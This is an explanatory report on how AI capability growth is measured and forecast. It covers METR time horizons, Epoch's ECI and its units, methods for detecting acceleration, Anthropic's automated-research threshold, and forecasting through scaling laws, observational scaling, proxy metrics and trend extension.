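METR changed what it tests for later models. In September 2026, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate difficult tasks, including a contest in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and some that call for judgment, to the horizon measurement.

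Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't mark these judgment tasks, so a time horizon built from automatically scored tasks leaves them out.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

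METR's curve assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount, whether it goes from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each system has its own ability α, while β and f are the same for all systems. The curve f is a spline, a smooth line made of several joined pieces, and it cannot fall as tasks get longer. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, but this did not improve its predictions. A shared spline is fitted to the results of all 26 systems, so it is less likely to fit the noise in any single system's results.

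Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows for the similarity of tasks in the same family. To check both versions, they held out a fifth of the families at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the results on the held-out families. They compared these predictions with those of a METR fit in which all systems share a slope, which METR had found to predict better than its standard fit. Both spline versions had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

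The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A system therefore needs much less extra ability to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

This mostly changes how to interpret results for models from the GPT-4 era. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length. A small error in the estimate of a system's ability therefore produces a large error in its horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's intervals for failing to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and which it describes as obviously more capable. The flat stretch may be part of the reason.

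The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The overall exponential trend also still holds, because the fit does not use release dates and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the pattern. They found that their ability values, α, could be rescaled to match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore work better as a general score for ability at software tasks than as literal task lengths.

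The straight part of the curve may not continue past 30 hours, the length of the longest of the 228 tasks. Outside software, human time may predict difficulty poorly. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos.

### Converting between capability scores and horizons

Ho and colleagues, whose scale underlies the ECI, fitted a formula that turns a capability score C into a horizon in minutes:

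horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4, at 1.60, comes out at 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, at about three hours. METR's January values were 3.5 minutes and just over three and a half hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 and so doubles it about every four months. (Their main text says around five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four.)

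The formula predicted the horizons of models left out of the fit with the R² of 0.85 mentioned earlier. Most of the benchmarks behind C don't involve long programming tasks, so this is decent evidence that METR's results don't just reflect its choice of tasks. A single benchmark can predict horizons far less accurately, even if it tests programming. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were less accurate than assigning every model the average horizon.

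The formula gives a plausible answer well outside the data it came from. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 169 is 19 points above GPT-5's. One ECI point equals 0.034 or 0.042 of Ho and colleagues' units, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the index. This puts Astra's horizon between 33 and 57 hours, a range that includes the reported work week. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons in the ECI and has refitted the index several times.

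Agreement between the two measures can't show that either predicts performance on ordinary work well, because both rely mainly on self-contained tasks with easily checked answers. It also doesn't show whether equal steps on either scale are equal gains in capability.

### Horizons on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete its own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

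Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, a small fraction of a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that extrapolating METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do on real research tasks, and that the gap is widening.

The evidence supports Naam on the size of the gap, although part of it comes from whose working time is measured. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so two hours of their work might take one of METR's newcomers much longer. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. The March figures give a horizon of about 50 minutes by the same method, which implies that the horizon doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. Naam's claim concerns the 80% horizon from June to October, and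 the two measures could well have grown at different rates.

Two success rates per month provide little data for fitting a curve, and averaging across tasks makes it hard to see large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 35% of those that involved launching one. Those two figures would be more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate than either time horizon.

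## Judging how fast capability is growing

METR's time horizons have doubled every few months, which looks like explosive growth, while the ECI has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year over the same period, which looks gradual. The two measures cover many of the same models, so most of the difference in shape must come from the scales. An evaluator has to know what a unit on each scale represents before asking whether progress is speeding up.

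### What a claim about pace needs

An ordinal scale only puts systems in order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit also means the same difference everywhere. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length, time and FLOP are measured on ratio scales. Celsius is not a ratio scale because its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

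| Claim | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| The new system is more capable than the old one | Ordinal |
| Capability rose more this year than last year | Interval |
| Progress is twice as fast as it used to be | Interval |
| Capability has doubled | Ratio |
| Capability grows by the same percentage every year | Ratio |

Unlike the last two claims, the third compares two gains, and their ratio doesn't depend on where zero is. If a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C in the first hour and from 20 °C to 40 °C in the second, the second rise is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 36 degrees, and the ratio is still two. A claim that the pace of progress has doubled therefore doesn't need a true zero, but it does need units that stay equal over the whole range.

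### The same progress on two axes

The formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into time horizons shows how the same history can produce differently shaped curves on the two measures. In this example, the best model starts at GPT-4's level and gains 0.55 capability units a year, the average rate they found.

| | Capability | Gain | 50% horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | | 3.8 minutes | |
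| After 1 year | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| After 2 years | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| After 3 years | 3.25 | 0.55 | 27.6 hours | 24 hours |

The capability column shows no acceleration, while in the horizon column each year's gain is much larger than the last. METR's own data show the same contrast. The share of its tasks that the best models complete has risen roughly in a straight line, with a bend in 2024, and every rise of six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

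In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds the same ambiguity in chess. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. A chess program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, by 78% a year. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

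Whether growth is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the choice of measure. A score that rises with time t as t¹⁰ grows faster and faster, but its logarithm, 10 × log t, grows more and more slowly. Claims that growth is "faster than exponential" also depend on the measure. If a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continues in this way, it outpaces any exponential, but its logarithm follows a roughly quadratic curve.

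Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in ten tasks, and one that gets 99% right fails once in a hundred. At 100% the time between failures is infinite, though reliability has risen by only one percentage point. Ord thinks the time horizon is somewhat similar. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kinds of task, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

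### Taking horizons literally

How large a model update looks depends on whether time horizons are compared on a linear or a logarithmic scale. METR's corrected time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this update's gain of 426 minutes would exceed all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale the update looks far more ordinary, at about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

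These two models make the problem look worse than usual, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is so uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the update is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But better estimates wouldn't remove the problem, because whenever a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as it had in all its previous growth.

Time horizons may be growing exponentially partly because the time a person needs for a task rises steeply as the task gets harder for them. An adult who has memorised the multiplication tables answers in a second what takes a child a minute, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an afternoon. Psychologists who model completion times treat ability as a multiplier on time. METR's engineers did maintenance work on METR's code about ten times as fast as the outsiders it timed, though few people would call them ten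 times as capable. If difficulty works this way, steady gains in AI ability will produce exponential growth in horizons, and the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of capability.

Employers buy labour by the hour, so a system that handles tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. But economic value can be only loosely connected to task horizons, as the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's results on its own research tasks shows. The data don't determine what "capability" should mean, so a chart of horizons in minutes isn't evidence of accelerating capability without an argument that minutes are the right units.

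### Where the ECI's units come from

Epoch AI built the ECI for comparisons over long periods. It treats the index as linear in capability and reads a change in the trend as a real change in pace, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

The best argument for this reading is that the fit uses no data on release dates or training compute, yet Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line over time and against the logarithm of training compute. The rankings also match users' experience of the models, and the scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons well.

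The straight line over time is weak evidence that the units are equal, because it shows this only if real progress was steady, which is the question at issue. Training compute is a more independent check. If ECI-style units are equal, a tenfold increase in compute with the same training recipe should probably add the same number of units anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues could test this on three families of models from Meta, with four models in each. Their estimates imply that tenfold more compute added about 0.41 units for LLaMA, 0.46 for LLaMA 2 and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. The newest family might have a different recipe with different returns, or a unit might represent more capability at its level, but twelve models are too few to tell.

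Critics of the index object that its units come from an assumption, the S-curve used in the fit, which determines how much capability a rise in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The straight line, which predicted scores about as well, would make the second gain only 1.7 times the first. IQ units also come from an assumed curve. Test designers rank people and fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

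Changing the curve would probably not alter the broad picture. The chart looks similar even if we ignore the distances between models and replace each model's ECI with its rank, because the two correlate at about 0.97. However, rank is a poor measure of pace. A company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would seem to have made a hundred steps of progress. The ECI doesn't have this fault, but it depends on which benchmarks people choose to write.

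Designers build benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark spreads its scores over a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements produce large rises in score, and capability can seem to be growing quickly when it has almost stalled. The fit distinguishes fast growth from a near stall by estimating each benchmark's slope. This requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. If the curves can have any rising shape, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

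Education researchers have a similar problem when they combine tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence about which method is right.

An evaluator could get better units by building benchmarks that all have the same slope. One unit of ability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, just as 400 Elo points always multiply the odds of winning by ten. That would be a real interval scale for answering test questions. Being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it, so a scale for winning is nearly all anyone needs. Being good at mathematics is less closely tied to answering benchmark questions, so equal steps on the benchmark scale may not be equal steps in mathematical ability.

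### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect an acceleration by simulating models whose capability rises at a constant rate that suddenly doubles, and benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily throughout. They generated benchmark scores from these and fitted the capability scale to the scores alone. They then fitted two joined straight lines to the capability estimates for the best models, with the meeting point also fitted to the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

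With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew 4.1-fold on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline level. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

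The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation. If an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled its pace, and the method would catch 90% of real doublings, an alarm raises that probability to only about 21%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

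The simulated benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, so the experiment also doesn't test the critics' main worry, that the benchmarks might change in character at the same time as the models.

### The bend of 2024

On real data, the method finds a break in spring 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm. At about the same time, the doubling time of METR's horizons fell from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75.

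The obvious cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The fitted break in the trend comes several months before these models appeared, but a fit to so few points may not date it precisely. A forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

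The critics offer another explanation. Around 2024, evaluators introduced many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models were trained for. If these tests make up more of the index at its upper end, "general capability" there means something closer to reasoning, and models good at reasoning will seem to have leapt ahead. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards do separate models more sharply. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep if the fit does not penalize large values.

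METR's test may contain a similar switch from single-step to multi-step tasks. About a quarter of its tasks are single short steps, and most of the rest are longer and require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Steady improvement would therefore produce slow gains on the short tasks and rapid gains on the long ones. The best models' progress on METR's test did speed up at about the point where they had finished the short tasks. If both measures show faster progress because both switched to multi-step tasks, their agreement doesn't confirm that capability accelerated.

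Epoch AI has compared the index with three narrower measures and found the 2024 acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. The critics can account for all three results. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so its trend doesn't depend on joining old tests to new ones, while most of the mathematics benchmarks date from 2024 or later. But a real acceleration that was stronger in some skills than in others would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require running models from before and after the break on one fixed set of tasks that was not written with reasoning models in mind.

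Until then, the factor of 1.95 describes only the index, and the size of any acceleration in capability is uncertain. If one unit in the lower part of the scale represented twice as much capability as one in the upper part, capability would not have accelerated at all.

The index has shown no clear second bend since. It rose 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, or about 18 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5 in September 2026, which continues the same rate. Before the break, the pace was roughly 8 points a year, if 0.042 of Ho and colleagues' units equal one ECI point. These are rates between record holders, and a line fitted through all the record-setting models would give somewhat different figures. About two months after GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher, a rate of 27 points a year,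 but one model is not enough to establish a new trend when revisions of the index alone can move a score by three points.

### Acceleration inside a company

AI companies have a particular reason to watch for acceleration, because progress could speed up further as AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, therefore includes a threshold for automated research. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's capabilities and risks, a model reaches this threshold if it can either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

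Faster progress shows that a feedback loop has started only if AI is causing the acceleration. The rate of progress might also double because a company hires more people or buys more chips. Anthropic first checks whether progress has accelerated overall. If it has, Anthropic looks for the cause. If it hasn't, Anthropic is reasonably sure that AI isn't causing an acceleration, though this could be wrong if AI's contribution offset a slowdown from something else, such as a shortage of chips.

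Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of the ECI, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from this version are not comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fits two straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models was used as the break between the lines.

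That range is wide because so few models determine the later slope. With the most recent break, it depends on the step from one model to the next. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Claude Mythos Preview accurately, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The company still concluded that its progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

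- Interviews with the staff involved indicated that people had made the main advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this the most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, since the details are confidential.
- The slope reflects the work of earlier models, which helped to build Claude Mythos Preview. The new model's own effect on research would appear only in its successors.
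- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of 2, and thought that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
- Employees made several early claims that the model had produced major research results on its own. On investigation, its contributions were smaller or different from what people had first thought.

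The third reason allows a rough calculation. If a fortyfold gain in productivity would double the pace of progress, and the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, then a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. But the fourfold figure comes from a survey, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. Outsiders can't check the survey or the interviews, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail.

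*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that the model could succeed half the time at tasks more than two work weeks long, and explored what would follow if task horizons then doubled every month. It set aside the possibility that the model was an outlier. A comment on the analysis quotes later figures from Anthropic, which put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the trend.

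The commenter took this as a sign that Claude Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research much. The sign is weak, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Claude Mythos Preview and so did not advance the company's frontier. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, above the old trend and statistically level with Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI and no clear sign of a further bend in the trend, but called the evidence inconclusive. It left Claude Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model, even though its score was nominally the highest the company had measured. The other evidence, internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, is only partly public.

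Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) suggests measuring how much training compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of capability, which avoids some of the trouble with units. The warning sign is software progress within 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020–23 pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. For a company that used to halve its compute requirement every year, that means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. Under the proposal, a company that saw this sign would pause development unless it had strong protections in place.

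Compute is a ratio scale, and the benchmark only has to show that two models are equally capable, so the result doesn't depend on the units used for capability. The long window also makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger the alarm. But outsiders can't yet measure this quantity precisely enough. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but plausible values range from no reduction to fiftyfold. A company could measure it more precisely by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing them directly.

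### Reporting a claim about pace

A reader can check a claim that progress has sped up or slowed down if the evaluator publishes:

- the measure and its edition, and whether the claim concerns the score itself or its logarithm;
- the models included, their release dates, and the rule for deciding which count as the frontier;
- both slopes with their uncertainty, and how the ratio changes when the break moves by one model;
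- which benchmarks entered during the period, and the result on a set of tasks that stayed the same;
- the harness and token budget for old and new models;
- how often the method reports an acceleration in simulated data that contain none;
- for any claim that AI caused the change, the evidence on staff, computing power and research methods, and who outside the company has examined it.

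## Forecasting the scores of the next system

An evaluator who knows how fast scores have risen can try to forecast the scores of a system that nobody has trained yet. Developers want such forecasts because the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, and because precautions against a dangerous ability take time to prepare. The four main forecasting procedures need different data.

| Procedure | What the forecaster needs | What it predicts |
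|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Small models trained in the same way as the planned one | The planned model's loss and, less reliably, its task scores |
| Observational scaling | Public scores of many models, and their training compute | Scores within reach of a given amount of compute |
| Proxy measures | Access to the model, or to a small version of it | How models will rank, or how a model's score will develop |
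| Trends and expert judgement | Past scores with release dates, or a panel of forecasters | The best score on a future date |

### From compute to loss to task scores

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss on a long text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, which would rise to 1.39 if the probability were 25%.

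Loss falls smoothly as training compute C grows, and a scaling law describes the curve:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The forecaster trains a series of small models, fits a, b and c to their losses, and then inserts the planned model's compute to predict its loss.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company forecast the model's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it came very close to the actual loss.

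OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the Python programming problems in HumanEval, because loss doesn't show whether a model can write a working program. It assumed that minus the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. If a small model passes a problem 10% of the time and one with ten times the compute passes it 20% of the time, minus the natural logarithm of the pass rate falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a factor of 0.70. After three more tenfold increases in compute it would be 0.55, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 58%.

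OpenAI registered these forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

The same report describes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. If someone pays $10 for a 50% chance of $100 and loses, the bet was still a good one, because it would gain $40 on average. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt first gives examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model may wrongly learn to judge bets by their outcomes. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling, but GPT-4 reversed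 the trend.

GPT-4 is one model, and OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish. To find out how often task scores follow loss, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study. Forecasters usually assume a formula such as

score = A × e^(g × loss) + B

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely followed this kind of curve. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, improved suddenly at larger scales, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

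The pattern could also change with details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one research group's scores went up and down as loss fell, while another group's improved steadily. Both groups trained models on the same text collection but used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training collection looked better than another when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on program code.

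The 39% figure is a share of tasks, not the size of a forecasting error. Lourie and colleagues also warn that the studies they reused may share biases. A developer can check the fit on its own small models and forecast scores only for the tasks that pass, but it then has no forecast for the others.

Multiple-choice scoring is one reason the next system's scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option 30% and no wrong option more than 25%, while a larger model gives the right option 40% but one wrong option 45%. Only the small model is marked correct, even though the larger one gives the right option a higher probability.

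Changing the training data can also break the link between loss and capability. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss tracks capability across changes in model size and design as long as the training data stay the same. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions, and found that models trained with equal compute scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. A forecast based on small runs is therefore less reliable if the developer improves the data before the large run.

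### Scores near zero

Forecasts are worst when every existing model scores close to zero, because very different future scores are then consistent with the same results. For example, two benchmarks on the scale of Ho and colleagues might both have a slope of 4 but difficulties of 4.0 and 4.5. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score about 0.5% on the first and 0.06% on the second. If each has 50 problems, GPT-5 will most likely solve none on either, and the benchmarks will look equally hard. But after two years of progress at 0.55 units a year, the best model should score 27% on the first and 5% on the second. After a third year, it should score 77% and 31%.

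Forecasts for the newest benchmarks probably predict success too late. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models have done well on them. Few models had done well on FrontierMath Tier 4 when Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

OpenAI's HumanEval formula has a similar weakness because zero has no logarithm. A small model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing 200 attempts in a row. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes abilities that small models lack entirely, which are often the ones safety forecasts are meant to predict. Some abilities may also appear suddenly, and even precise measurements of small models would not help predict those.

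### Boundaries drawn from public models

Few outsiders have a series of small models trained in the same way as a company's next system. Observational scaling instead uses models that are already public. As Ge and colleagues describe it, the method that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024 uses principal component analysis to find a few underlying abilities in published benchmark results, then relates these abilities to compute and to task scores. The forecaster doesn't have to train any models, but the abilities the method finds depend on which benchmarks people have run.

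Training compute may also be a poor predictor of most of those abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that three components accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores on six benchmarks, but only the first rose clearly with training compute.

Their main method predicts the score that a model with a given amount of compute can reach after good post-training, rather than the score of a typical model. They used about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,400 more. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve of score against the logarithm of compute. They penalised a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, so that 98% of models fall below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) and 54% on the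 hardest level of MATH (competition problems).

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, fitting the curve on one period and checking it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. However, a boundary that was far too high would also pass this test, because the share can't exceed 100%, which is only two points above the target.

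The average penalty on the new models is a better test because it also rises when the curve is too high. It was about a fifth lower than with a flat boundary that ignores compute, so knowing a model's compute only moderately improves the forecast. The test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it doesn't show how well the curve would predict a model larger than any before it.

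In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of training compute kept rising. In a second fit, based on model size and date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. By the usual rule of thumb, training such a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the boundary of 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP, which pools models from different periods, was far too low for the newest ones. On MMLU-Pro, the same fit rises from 15% to 52% for a model of this size, and larger models keep a clear lead.

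### Proxy measures

A forecaster with access to a model can look for a quantity that improves before the score does. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well the model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that cannot solve an olympiad problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step when given the earlier steps, so the proxy can rise while the model's score is still zero.

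The "expert" solutions came from three strong AI models. The researchers made 80 proxies by combining ten measures, such as whether the expert's token is among the evaluated model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. They then ranked 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. For every pair of tests, they used scores on the other four to learn how to combine the proxies.

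The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, against 0.36 for rankings by loss on ordinary web text. A single proxy, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used very small models to choose among 25 collections of training text for a model with a billion parameters. Choosing by the proxies was as accurate as choosing by ordinary test scores and took about 10,000 times less compute. Forecasts of a model's accuracy made with the proxies early in its training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, had about half the error of other methods.

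A developer can use a good ranking to choose between designs, but not to tell whether the chosen model will score 40% or 80%. Ge and colleagues predict the score itself. They compute loss on 550 examples, learn how much each token should count, and use smaller models in a series to predict the scores of larger ones. Their mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical miss of about three percentage points.

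In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) speed up testing during training. They train a small network, called a probe, to read a model's internal activations and estimate the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. On the open model OLMo 3 7B, this cut the time for an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes.

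If one question that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong are picked at random, the probe gives the first a higher estimate about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for predictions from loss and 50% for guessing. These figures come from the same saved copy of the model that the probe was trained on. Liu and colleagues report that probes also work on later copies. But a probe only works on a model that already exists, so it can give developers earlier warning during a run but can't forecast scores before the run starts.

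All these proxies need example tasks, and most also need solutions or scores. They can't be used to anticipate an ability that nobody has written a task for.

### Extending a trend

The simplest procedure is to fit a line to past results and extend it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a series of such results for computer security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 80% time horizons for tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates.

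In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the horizon would reach 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI also checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range indicates a stable fit to past models, but the next two models still landed well above the line. AISI describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction".

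The test can't show how far above the line they were, because AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Later versions of an existing model are also events to forecast, since a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

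Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend in the same way. The 95% interval for its slope runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Converted into time horizons, three more years of growth from GPT-5's level would give a horizon between about 440 and 5,000 hours by October 2028. The conversion is exponential, so a modest uncertainty about the slope becomes an elevenfold uncertainty about the horizon. (They give a central forecast of 17 weeks of 168 hours, but their own formula gives about 8.)

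### When the training method changes

All of these methods assume that the next system's scores will depend on compute, data or time in the same way as earlier scores did. A new training method changes that relationship. Small models trained with the old method don't show what the new one will add, and a line through past scores only extends the old rate of improvement.

Extending the capability trend up to September 2024 gave a slightly low forecast for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues chose that date because it was close to the worst case, so forecasts from other dates should usually do better.

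A small error in capability units can be a large error in practice. A forecaster who assumed that the pace before the 2024 break would continue would be 0.34 units too low after a year at the faster pace. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the forecast time horizon would be too short by a factor of about 3.5. Training compute also became a less complete input for forecasts with the arrival of reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they reason during the test.

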